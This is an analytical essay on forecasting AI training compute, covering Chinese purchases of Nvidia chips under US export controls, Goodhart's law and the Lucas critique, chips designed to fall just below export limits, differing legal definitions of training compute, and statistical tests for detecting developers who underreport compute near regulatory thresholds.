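A company's refusal to buy chips is evidence of its expectations only if its motive is known. *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (Kwon, 2026) reports that Chinese companies were reluctant to buy the RTX 6000D, an Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, in 2025 because they thought it too expensive for its performance. Nvidia later discontinued it, and its price in China doubled. By October 2026 companies were rushing to order the RTX PRO 5500, which performs about as well. Kwon attributes the change to prolonged American export controls and a worsening shortage of compute.

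ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of the new cards, at about $11,400 each, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Total Chinese orders exceeded six million, but Nvidia expected to make at most three million for all customers in 2027. It reportedly told partners that they might receive only 5 to 10 per cent of their orders, which would be 300,000 to 600,000 of the six million cards. Buyers who expect rationing often order more than they need, so the orders probably overstate demand as well as deliveries.

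One buyer did mention policy. Kwon reports that Tansun Technology, which is listed in Shenzhen, agreed in October to buy 20,000 of the cards but warned in its stock-exchange filing that shortages or foreign technology rules could delay or reduce delivery.

Policy reversals also affect where companies plan to use their chips. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), the US licences allowed each approved company up to 100,000 H200s, but most had to stay outside mainland China. Three months after that article, the United States tightened its rules on overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. Any company that had responded to Beijing's limits by planning to run its H200s abroad now had to reconsider. Such companies had some warning, because the House of Representatives had already passed a bill to control remote access, as Tang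 (2026) notes in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. A separate Senate proposal would let Congress review licences to sell advanced chips to China, so companies have reason to expect more changes.

The H200 figures give forecasters very different estimates of compute. Ten licences for up to 100,000 chips each would allow as many as a million. People familiar with the matter described deliveries of tens of thousands to the large internet companies, not counting small quantities that arrived by indirect routes. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong add no compute until someone installs them, and that number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If an H200 costs more than the weaker RTX PRO 5500, the $2.4 billion of licensed products that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to 25 October would cover at most about 210,000 chips. Either most of the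 600,000 came from sales in other quarters, or one of the figures is misleading.

### What a stockpile does to a forecast

Chips last several years, so a company's compute depends on everything it bought over that period. In an invented example, a company uses each chip for four years, counting the year of purchase, and wants to own 400,000. It normally buys 100,000 a year. In year 1 it expects a ban and buys 200,000. The ban lasts through years 2 and 3, and the government then lifts it.

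| Year | Rule | Chips bought | Chips owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sales allowed | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| 1 | Sales allowed, ban expected | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| 2 | Ban | 0 | 400,000 |
| 3 | Ban | 0 | 300,000 |
| 4 | Sales allowed | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| 5 | Sales allowed | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| 6 | Sales allowed | 0 | 400,000 |

In year 2 the company buys no chips but still owns as many as it did before it expected the ban. Its compute doesn't fall below the normal level until year 3, and then only by a quarter. A forecaster who estimates compute from current sales will therefore underestimate it in both years.

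The error reverses when sales resume. In year 4 the company buys 200,000 chips to make up for the years it missed, raising its total from 300,000 to 400,000. Its purchases fall back to zero in year 6, because it has no chips from year 2 to replace. A forecaster who expects it to keep buying 200,000 a year will predict that it eventually owns 800,000, twice as many as it wants.

The example leaves out growth. A developer that keeps 400,000 chips while its foreign competitors double theirs falls behind. The stockpile also runs out sooner if demand grows.

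The H20 stockpile was probably much smaller than the one in the example. If the companies received a third of a year's supply, it would have lasted about four months at the normal rate of use, and less if they needed some of those chips immediately. The halt in H20 sales lasted about three months, so a forecaster who concluded from it that Chinese companies had run short of H20s could easily have been wrong.

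The companies wanted H20s largely to run models, and Kwon reports the same of the RTX PRO 5500. Such purchases add to training compute, *C*, mainly by freeing other chips for training, so a forecaster should not count all of them towards *C*.

Buying chipmaking machines adds to the supply of chips later than buying chips does, but for longer, because a factory must install the machines before they produce anything and can then use them for many years. Machines that Chinese companies bought in 2023 could still be making chips after those companies have retired the H20s they bought in 2025. The customs data do not show how many of those machines can make chips suitable for AI.

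## Goodhart's law and the manipulation of a measured proxy

Buying chips early gives a company more compute, whereas understating its compute changes only the recorded number. Goodhart's law is the name usually given to the problem of such understatement, although it began as a remark about the Bank of England's attempts to control the British money supply in the early 1970s.

### The money supply in Britain, 1971–73

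In the late 1960s, British officials controlled credit by setting ceilings on bank lending, and the large London banks ran a cartel that fixed interest rates on deposits and loans. In 1971 a reform called Competition and Credit Control abolished both, and the Bank of England planned to influence lending mainly through interest rates instead. The Bank had some reason for confidence, because in 1970 two of its economists, Charles Goodhart and Andrew Crockett, had found quite a stable relationship between money, output and prices (*Changing Fortunes of Central Banking*, 2018).

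The Bank's measures of money included M1, which consisted of cash and current accounts, and M3, which also included deposits that paid interest. Goodhart (2014) recalls in *Competition and Credit Control* that M3 was the "official index". Early in 1971 he advised his colleagues to rely on M1, because he expected the reform to cause large, unpredictable shifts in M3 that would mean little for the economy. The Bank's paper to the Treasury kept only a weak version of this advice.

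Once the cartel had gone, banks competed for deposits by paying more for them, while keeping loan rates low to attract borrowers. At times in 1972 and 1973 a company could earn more on a deposit than it paid on a loan. A company that borrowed £1 million at 9 per cent and deposited it at 10 per cent would make £10,000 a year, and both bank lending and M3 would rise by £1 million, although nobody had spent anything. Officials called this the merry-go-round. One of the Bank's main tools, ordering banks to lodge "special deposits" with it, made this worse because it left banks short of funds, so they bid even harder for customers' deposits.

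M3 grew by £3.7 billion in six months of 1973, an annual rate of almost 30 per cent. Officials had forecast £1 billion less. An official analysis from that October put most of the error down to an £890 million underestimate of bank lending. It attributed perhaps a third of that underestimate to the merry-go-round, in which companies borrowed from banks to redeposit the money at a higher rate. Goodhart gives interest rates a larger role. Even when a company could not profit from borrowing, cheap loans gave it less reason to pay its bills out of its deposits, which kept both lending and M3 higher. M1 stayed close to the level predicted from past data. *Financial Deregulation in the early 1970s* (Needham, 2011) describes the Bank's money demand equations as "spectacularly wrong" in 1972.

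At the end of 1973 the Bank began to penalise banks that bid for additional interest-bearing deposits. Goodhart had devised the scheme, and his colleague Gilbert Wood named it the "corset" because it was an external constraint that concealed internal flab.

The companies on the merry-go-round borrowed because it was profitable, and M3 rose as a side effect. None of them was trying to change M3, so the episode that gave Goodhart's law its name was not a clear case of anyone manipulating a measure.

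### Goodhart's remark and the later slogan

Relationships between money and incomes had broken down in many countries by 1975, when Goodhart discussed the problem at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. In his paper, which he reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), he wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. He had noticed that the breakdown seemed worst for whichever measure of money a country had chosen as its target.

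The better-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in a 1997 article on audits of British universities that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in a glossary of research practice, gives the original reference. Goodhart wrote about a relationship between two things, such as money and spending, and claimed only that it will "tend to" collapse, whereas Strathern wrote about a single measure and allowed no exceptions. Her wording also leaves open whether people have falsified the measure or it is still accurate but no longer moves with the thing it stood for. These are different problems for a forecaster who predicts capability from compute.

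The psychologist Donald Campbell was more explicit about dishonesty. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it monitors. For example, a school might corrupt its exam results by falsifying them, or distort its teaching by covering only what is on the exam. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) says Campbell probably had the idea before Goodhart.

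### Four ways a proxy can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that people commonly group under the law. In its basic set-up, a regulator cares about a goal *G* but can observe only a measure *M*, and selects whatever has a high enough *M*.

In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus random error:

***M* = *G* + error**

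A high *M* usually reflects both a high *G* and a large error. If *G* and the error are normally distributed and vary equally, an item two units above average on *M* will on average be only one unit above average on *G*. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are sufficiently more common than very large values of *G*, then among the items with the highest *M*, a higher *M* goes with a lower *G*.

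Luck may explain part of what Goodhart saw. Governments tended to target the measure of money that had previously had the most stable relationship with incomes, and some of that stability was probably luck. The relationship would then have weakened even if nobody had reacted to the target. But luck alone would have left the chosen measure about as unreliable as the others, and Goodhart remembered it as less reliable than they were.

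The extremal variant arises when selection pushes the measure beyond the range people have studied. The relationship between the measure and the goal may have been more complicated than a straight line all along, or it may change past some point. For instance, an instrument may read low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for.

The causal variant arises when the regulator's own action breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. Manheim gives the example of a class in which students at the front get better marks. If the teacher moves the weakest students to the front, the relationship will probably disappear, because sitting there did not cause the better marks.

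In the adversarial variant, someone whose aims differ from the regulator's breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. If the teacher in Manheim's example announces that marks will depend partly on where students sit, students have a reason to move forward whether or not they learn more there, and marks become a worse measure of learning.

| Variant | Example with training compute | Whose behaviour breaks the link |
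|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The models with the most compute include some whose developers wasted it, so the group is less capable than its compute suggests | Nobody's |
| Extremal | A line fitted to models below 10²⁵ FLOP gives a poor prediction for a model of 10²⁷ FLOP | Nobody's |
| Causal | A government gives chips to laboratories without experienced engineers, and their capability rises less than past data implied | The regulator's |
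| Adversarial | A developer leaves some operations out of its count to stay below a threshold | The developer's |

Only the adversarial variant involves gaming. The regressional and extremal variants are statistical failures that would occur even if every developer reported honestly and did not change its behavior in response to the rules. A forecaster can allow for the regressional variant by using a fitted equation to predict scores from compute, as Mertens and colleagues did, because the fitted slope reflects the usual scatter.

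Manheim and Garrabrant also describe the cobra effect, a kind of adversarial failure that fits compute thresholds well. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. More generally, when a regulator rewards people for changing a measure, they look for something that affects the measure and that the regulator had assumed was fixed. For compute, that could be the method of counting. Before thresholds existed, developers gained little by choosing one definition of training compute over another, so forecasters could treat the definition as fixed, but a threshold gives developers a reason to change it.

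Manheim and Garrabrant say that these modern categories do not match what Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas originally discussed, and that the variants often occur together. British monetary policy was closest to the causal variant, because the authorities abolished the cartel whose fixed interest rates had helped make M3 predictable.

### Is Goodhart's law the same as the Lucas critique?

Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of the Lucas critique but is simpler, and also broader because it applies to the authorities too. Officials who have set a target want to show that they met it, so they may tolerate manipulation to claim a success. In AI regulation, an agency that wants its threshold to look effective would have little reason to question a compute count that fell just below it.

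Goodhart credits a 2003 paper by the economists Alec Chrystal and Paul Mizen with helping to turn his joke into a serious idea. Others have treated Goodhart's law as a version of Lucas's argument. Manheim calls it a precursor, and Scott Sumner, in *Goodhart's Law and NGDP targeting*, calls it "sort of a humorous riff". *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) cites Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique as warnings that people change their behaviour once they know the measure or the policy behind it.

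Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, finds Goodhart's law "very similar" to the Lucas critique but more pessimistic. Lucas proposed that forecasters model how people would respond to a new policy, whereas Goodhart said only that the old relationship would tend to collapse. Steele imagines a government that notices a correlation between sales of wedding rings and births a year or so later, and restricts ring sales to slow population growth. Couples marry without rings and have children anyway. The policy fails because ring sales never caused births, not because anyone anticipated the policy or misreported anything, so it is a causal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms.

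Smith (2013), in *Two versions of Goodhart's Law*, denies that the law generalises the Lucas critique and considers Goodhart's original wording false. For example, governments encouraged hand-washing because it was associated with less disease, and it still is. When a petrol tax raises prices, people drive less, just as they did when prices rose for other reasons. One reader objected that people would misreport how often they washed their hands if the rewards were large enough. Smith agreed that this happens, but replied that the false reports were few compared with the real improvement.

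Smith's examples show that controlling a measured quantity need not destroy its relationship with an outcome it causes. Compute helps cause capability, so a threshold should not by itself make extra operations less useful, but it may make the reported number of operations less accurate.

Much of the disagreement comes from using both terms broadly. For forecasting AI capability, it is more useful to ask what each mechanism requires. Gaming requires a rule attached to a measure, and a gap between the measure and what it stands for. The Lucas mechanism requires only that a firm expect the rules to change. For example, a firm may buy machines before a tax credit expires, even if it reports every purchase accurately and the government has set no target.

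British banking offers examples of both gaming and the Lucas mechanism. Banks once had to hold a certain proportion of liquid assets, which they could quickly turn into cash. The authorities hoped to restrain lending by reducing the supply of such assets from the government, but commercial bills, a form of short-term business debt, also counted as liquid. Goodhart points out that banks could adjust their interest rates so that customers borrowed through bills instead of ordinary loans. This would be gaming, because a bank could meet the ratio and still lend to the same customers. Goodhart also describes companies that feared tighter controls and drew on overdrafts they had already arranged, before the bank could withdraw the offer. This was the Lucas mechanism, because the borrowing was real and the figures recorded it correctly.

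The Lucas critique and Goodhart's law can also apply to the same case. A developer that expects a compute threshold next year might change its accounting this year, so that its counts look consistent when the law takes effect. Its expectations determine when it acts, but the resulting error is in the measured compute.

### Miscounting operations and needing fewer of them

Gaming is easy to confuse with induced innovation because both can produce a capable model with low reported compute. Suppose two developers face a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and each would need 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train the model it wants with existing methods. Developer A uses all of that but reports only 0.9 × 10²⁶, leaving out the operations it used to generate artificial training text. Developer B finds a better training method and uses 0.9 × 10²⁶ in total. Both developers report the same compute, and their models get the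 same test scores.

Developer A has gamed the measure, while developer B has changed the technology. An auditor who counted every operation would raise A's compute figure to 1.5 × 10²⁶ but leave B's unchanged. A's model would then score about what the compute-capability equation predicts. With the slope of 0.79 from Mertens and colleagues, B's model would still score about 0.18 log-odds above its prediction, enough to raise a predicted score of 50 per cent to 54. A competitor could train a better model on the chips it already had by copying B's method, but would gain no capability by copying A's accounting.

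A regulator who worries about dangerous models may not care about this distinction, because in both cases a powerful model has escaped the legal duties. That may be why people apply Goodhart's law to both. In one online discussion of FLOP limits, a commenter argued that a legal limit would push researchers to get more out of each operation, and cited the slogan about measures and targets to explain why FLOP would then stop indicating danger. The commenter sensibly advised re-examining the link between FLOP and danger regularly, but was describing efficiency research, where the reported operations would be accurate and each one would produce more capability.

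The policy analyst Dean Ball describes the same incentive in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* without calling it Goodhart's law. He compares compute thresholds with American banking law, which treats banks differently according to their size. Banks generally want to grow, so they have a reason to cross a size threshold, whereas AI developers would like to use less compute even without regulation because it costs money. In Ball's view, a compute threshold strengthens this existing incentive.

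Ball's argument supports induced innovation more than gaming, but it also shows why the effect of induced innovation would be hard to separate from the baseline trend. One of his examples is a model from the company Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about one-eighteenth as many parameters. This does not show how much training compute Cohere saved, because a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a larger one trained on less.

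Another of his examples is harder to classify. The Japanese company Sakana AI combined existing open models into a new one that scored better than they did. This took very little compute because other developers had already done the training. If a law counts only the new operations, the combined model looks extraordinarily efficient. Adding the compute used to train the original models would show how much of that apparent efficiency comes from leaving out earlier training, and any remainder would be a real gain. Sakana gamed the measure only if it chose this method to stay below a limit, and otherwise the measure is just incomplete.

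### What gaming predicts

If developers are gaming a threshold, unusually many reported counts should fall just below it and unusually few just above it. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer that used 1.2 × 10²⁶ can get below it by omitting about 17 per cent of its operations. One that used 5 × 10²⁶ would have to omit 80 per cent, which would be much harder to justify to an inspector. A developer already below the threshold gains nothing by omitting any.

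Clustering just below a threshold would not by itself prove gaming, because a developer can also stay under the threshold by stopping its training run early. Its compute count is then accurate, and its model should be about as capable as expected from that count.

The other prediction is that the old relationship returns when someone measures the whole quantity. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) build a model with this property in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*. A statistician learns from honestly reported past data how a characteristic, *x*, predicts an outcome, and publishes the formula. People who want a high prediction, such as loan applicants, then exaggerate their *x*, but the relationship between the true *x* and the outcome never changes.

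Suppose each extra unit of *x* raises the prediction by *β*, and exaggerating by an amount *a* costs a person *ca*²/2, so that large lies cost disproportionately more than small ones. People will exaggerate until the next small addition costs as much as it gains them:

**exaggeration = *β*/*c***

**error in the prediction = *β* × exaggeration = *β*²/*c***

With *β* = 2 and *c* = 4, everyone exaggerates by half a unit, so every prediction is one unit too high. A statistician who knows the costs can correct this by subtracting one from each prediction, although people still bear the cost of exaggerating. The original formula would have needed no correction if it had been given the true values of *x*.

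Developers near a compute threshold want to report a low number, so manipulation makes the figure too low rather than too high. If a model is more capable than predicted only because its developer underreported compute, the gap should disappear when an auditor adds the missing operations back. If half the gap remains, underreporting explains only the other half.

The pattern would be less obvious if developers left operations out of their reports at every level of compute, not just near the limit. If they all began to report half their compute, the line relating scores to reported compute would keep its slope but sit about 0.24 log-odds higher. To a forecaster, this would look like a general doubling of compute efficiency, with no cluster near the limit to indicate underreporting.

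A full count of a new model's compute is useful only if forecasters count older models the same way. Most existing estimates leave out experiments and fine-tuning. If an auditor includes them for a new model, its compute figure will rise relative to those of older models, even if its developer reported honestly by the usual convention. The model would then look less efficient than it is, and the forecaster could mistake a difference in definitions for evidence of gaming.

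## Chips designed to legal limits and the counting of training compute

Export controls on chips also depend on proxies. The US government wants to stop China from training advanced AI models for military use, but nobody can directly measure how useful a chip is for that. The rules therefore set limits on technical specifications, and a seller needs a licence for chips that reach them. Nvidia designed the A800, the H800 and later the H20 for the Chinese market, each to stay below the limits in force at the time.

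### Processing power and interconnect speed

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China only if it met two conditions at once. The first was a processing score of at least 4,800. The Bureau of Industry and Security later named this score total processing performance (TPP). Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give a formula that amounts to:

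**TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation**

Chips can perform more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers, so TPP multiplies operations per second by the number of bits to offset this. Nvidia's A100, for example, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both give a TPP of 4,992.

The second condition was that the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's guide to the rule. This speed matters because a large training run uses thousands of chips that constantly share their results, and slow links make the processors spend more time waiting.

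Nvidia made the A800 by reducing the speed of the A100's main link. According to Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, a server maker's product guide, the link runs at 600 gigabytes per second on the A100 and 400 on the A800, and there is no other difference between the chips. The H800 was a similar adaptation of the newer H100. According to Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA H800 PCIe Gen5 GPUs*, it also differed in its performance on 64-bit numbers, which matter for scientific simulations but much less for training AI.

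| Chip | Rule Nvidia designed it to meet | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Main link (gigabytes per second) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | None | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | October 2022 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H800 (plug-in card) | October 2022 | 757 | about 12,100 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H20 | October 2023 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 |

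The H20 figures come from Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. Lenovo Press lists the H800 card at twice the speed shown here because it assumes that half of the numbers are zero and the chip can skip them. The US limits do not count that extra speed.

The H800 card scored two and a half times the processing limit but was still legal to sell, because it met only one of the two conditions for control. In October 2023 the Bureau wrote that some chips outside its original limits offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models, and it removed the interconnect test, as the National Law Review notes. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more was now controlled, including the A800 and the H800.

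The Bureau of Industry and Security also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. Without it, companies could have matched a restricted chip by buying several smaller ones. For example, four chips that each have a TPP of 1,700 have a combined TPP of 6,800, although each has only about a third of the TPP that the main limit allows. If each chip has an area of 250 square millimetres, its density is 6.8. The new rule controlled such chips because it covered any data-centre chip with a density of at least 5.92 and a TPP of at least 1,600.

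A lower tier covered data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Sellers could ship these to China if they notified the Bureau first and it did not object within 25 days.

The H20's TPP of 2,368 is just under the 2,400 threshold. To stay out of the lower tier, it also needed a density below 3.2, which at that TPP requires more than 740 square millimetres of silicon. In *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures.

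Because the 2023 rule no longer limited interconnect speed, Nvidia could give the H20 fast links. The H20's memory was also twice as fast as the H800 card's, although it had only a fifth of the processing power. When a language model writes text, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often matters more than processing speed. Patel and colleagues reported that one of Nvidia's new China chips, which they identify in their headline as the H20, was over 20 per cent faster than the H100 at running language models.

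The A800 fits the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law even though Nvidia did not misreport any specification, because Nvidia lowered one measured quantity by a third while keeping most of the training ability that the government wanted to restrict. The H20 is a mixed case. Its lower processing power slows training, as the government intended, but the chip remains very good at running models.

A forecaster who knows which chips a developer has can allow for these differences. A developer running 10,000 chips at 40 per cent of their maximum speed would need about 38 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP with H800 cards, 93 days with A800s and 195 days with H20s. If the A800's slower links reduced its speed to 35 per cent of the maximum, the run would take 106 days. The total would still be 10²⁵ FLOP, so the slower links would not make the compute-capability equation less accurate. But a forecaster who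 assumed 40 per cent when estimating training compute from the number of chips and the length of the run would overestimate it by about 14 per cent.

Changes in the limits can matter far more than such details. Del Sozzo and colleagues divide the TPP of Nvidia's best chip by the TPP of the best chip it could export to restricted countries. The ratio was 3.5 under the 2022 limits, rose to 23.6 under the stricter limits that followed, and returned to 3.5 after the United States approved the H200. These ratios don't account for memory, so they overstate the H20's disadvantage for running models.

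### What counts as training compute

Anyone has been able to calculate a chip's TPP from its data sheet since at least 2023, when the Bureau rewrote its instructions after companies complained that TPP could be calculated in several ways. Training compute is harder to define because a developer trains a model in stages. In pre-training, usually the longest stage, a language model learns to predict text. Later stages include fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's successful answers. Developers also use compute to generate synthetic data (artificial training text) and to train versions they abandon.

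Recital 111 of the European Union's AI Act, which guides how courts and regulators read the Act, counts compute used for activities intended to improve a model's capabilities before release, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. California's SB 53 counts compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer, but its definition does not mention synthetic data.

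Suppose a developer uses 0.80 × 10²⁶ FLOP for pre-training, 0.15 × 10²⁶ for later training, 0.10 × 10²⁶ to generate synthetic data and 0.30 × 10²⁶ on versions that it abandons. Whether the model passes a threshold of 10²⁶ depends on the definition:

| Operations included | Total (10²⁶ FLOP) | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 0.80 | No |
| Also later training | 0.95 | No |
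| Also synthetic data | 1.05 | Yes |
| Also abandoned versions | 1.35 | Yes |

The widest count is about 1.7 times the narrowest. A forecaster who mixed the two definitions could be wrong by about four percentage points on a score near 50 per cent.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend counting only pre-training, for three reasons. Fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, and about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. Many companies may also fine-tune the same model, so regulators would have to measure the compute again each time. The research linking compute to performance had also mostly measured pre-training. They did not think the exact method of measurement was critical, because the compute in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate a developer's compute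 grows 1.7-fold in four or five months, so even if a narrow definition keeps one model below a threshold, its successor may exceed it.

The argument about size is weaker if later training takes a large share of the total. A definition can harmlessly leave out 1 per cent of a developer's compute, but not half of it.

A separate problem arises when a company modifies a model that someone else trained. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, the company generally becomes responsible for the modified model if its changes take more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, this second threshold would be 10²⁵ FLOP. The company can apply the rule only if it knows or can estimate how much compute the original developer used.

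### Seven principles for counting compute

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven rules for lawmakers and standards bodies:

1. Count all the compute and technical costs of developing a model, including data preparation, abandoned versions and any "teacher" model whose outputs helped to train it.
2. Leave out the cost of open models and data that the developer obtained free from others.
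3. Leave out work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing child abuse images from the training data.
4. Accept reasonable estimates when exact figures are unavailable.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check, with reasons for each estimate and exemption.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that passing either one triggers the duties.
7. Update the thresholds and counting rules regularly, for instance every three or six months.

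The first principle contradicts guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Casper and colleagues say the Forum would count only complete training runs and leave out abandoned versions, which would let developers omit much of their work. Heim and Koessler recommend following the Forum's guidance. They want a number that developers can calculate easily and regulators can check, whereas Casper and colleagues worry more that developers will move work into whatever category the rules exempt.

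Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure excluded the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model used as a teacher for V3. The example shows how much a narrow count can leave out, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek was gaming a rule, because the company faced no threshold that would have rewarded a low figure.

The second principle needs an exception, because a developer could otherwise release a partly trained model publicly, continue training it and leave the earlier compute out of its total. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators might still count the compute used for anything the same developer released in, say, the six months before the project began. They also mention SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, which had a separate threshold for further training of a model it already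 covered.

Setting thresholds on both compute and cost makes gaming harder because developers can substitute one for the other. Synthetic data is cheap but takes a lot of compute to generate. A developer could stay below the compute threshold by paying human writers instead, which takes no compute, but the added expense could push it past the cost threshold.

These principles suit regulators better than forecasters. Exempting free models makes sense if the law is meant to cover what each developer adds, but a forecaster also has to count the compute used to train those models, as with Sakana's combined model. The itemised reports in the fifth principle would help forecasters, who could count the same categories for every model regardless of which total the law required.

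### Looking for a cluster below a threshold

Economists who study tax use bunching tests to detect people who adjust their income, or the income they report, to stay below a threshold where tax rises. They group taxpayers by income, fit a smooth curve to the number of people in each group well away from the threshold, and use the curve to predict how many people should be near it. More people than predicted just below the threshold, and fewer just above it, suggest that people are responding to the tax.

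The same method could work for training compute. In this invented example, each group covers an equal range on a logarithmic scale, and the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP:

| Training compute (10²⁶ FLOP) | Models predicted | Models observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.63–0.79 | 12 | 11 |
| 0.79–1.00 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.00–1.26 | 8 | 3 |
| 1.26–1.58 | 6 | 6 |

There are 16 models just below the threshold, where ten were expected, and three just above it, where eight were expected. If developers act independently and the predictions are right, the first group would contain 16 or more models about 5 per cent of the time, and the second would contain three or fewer about 4 per cent of the time. Both would happen together only about once in 500 cases, so this would be fairly strong evidence that developers are responding to the threshold.

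The real data in early 2025 included too few models for a convincing test. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite estimates that about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP in April of that year and only two exceeded 10²⁶. If 30 models were spread evenly between those two thresholds, each group of the width used above would contain three. A group would need at least seven before chance became an unlikely explanation.

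More models have come out since, but the figures are also unreliable. Outside estimates of compute can easily be wrong by a factor of two, so a model trained with 0.95 × 10²⁶ FLOP might appear anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.9 × 10²⁶, which would blur any cluster. Developers' own counts would be better, but the AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission only about models above the threshold. The notifications will therefore not show a cluster below it unless the Commission also asks for the smaller models' figures.

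Developers might also choose round numbers for their compute budgets, and 10²⁶ is a round number. Researchers could check for this by looking at the same range in years before any threshold existed, or at other round numbers with no legal significance.

Researchers who find a cluster can compare reported counts with independent estimates. If the reported counts cluster but good independent estimates do not, developers are probably leaving operations out of their counts. If both cluster, developers are probably training smaller models than they otherwise would.

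### A forecast as a comparison

Researchers could also compare the number of models above a threshold with a forecast based on earlier behaviour. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 165 models will have exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 (90 per cent interval 103 to 306) and that 81 will have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP (90 per cent interval 45 to 148).

The forecast starts from the total compute available for AI, which it projects to grow about 4.1-fold a year. It assumes that 40 per cent of this goes into training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. It then divides the training compute among large and small models in the same pattern as in the past. In 2023, for instance, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for about 90 per cent of training compute.

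The pattern comes from 296 models released between 2017 and 2023, mostly before any threshold existed, so few of their developers could have planned around one. The forecast is therefore a reasonable starting point for estimating what would have happened without a threshold.

The forecast is too uncertain to detect a modest effect from gaming. If 120 models exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, the total would be below the median forecast of 165 but still inside the interval, which starts at 103. Even a total below 103 might only mean that compute had grown more slowly than expected. The forecast would be more useful if it predicted the shape of the distribution, because slower growth would reduce the number of models across a wide range of compute, while gaming would mainly affect models near the threshold.

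Kumar and Manning also warn that the rules may make developers less willing to release covered models. If a company trains a large model but doesn't offer it in Europe, fewer models will fall under the AI Act, even though nobody has used less compute. On the other hand, the number of models above a threshold could be higher than they predict, because their data include only notable models.

They also consider a threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, whereas the number passing a fixed threshold rises every year. Developers would probably find a moving threshold harder to game, because they could not be sure where it would be when they finished training.

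### Whether staying below a threshold is worthwhile

Heim and Koessler think compute is hard to game because a developer that actually uses less will normally get a less capable model. They also see a compute threshold as only a first filter, to be followed by tests of the model's capabilities. A developer gains less by staying under the threshold when the duties it automatically triggers are lighter.

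A rough calculation shows which developers might still cut back. Suppose every doubling of compute is worth the same amount to a developer, and that without the law it would keep adding compute until the last operation only just paid for itself. Let *C* be the compute it would then choose, *L* the threshold (both in units of 10²⁶ FLOP) and *p* the price of 10²⁶ FLOP. Then:

**loss from stopping at the threshold = *p* × [*C* · ln(*C*/*L*) − (*C* − *L*)]**

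The first term is the value of the lost capability, and the second is the compute the developer no longer has to pay for. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $70 million. If the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer that wanted to use 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would lose only about $1.3 million by stopping there. One that wanted 1.5 × 10²⁶ would lose $7.6 million, and one that wanted 5 × 10²⁶ would lose $283 million.

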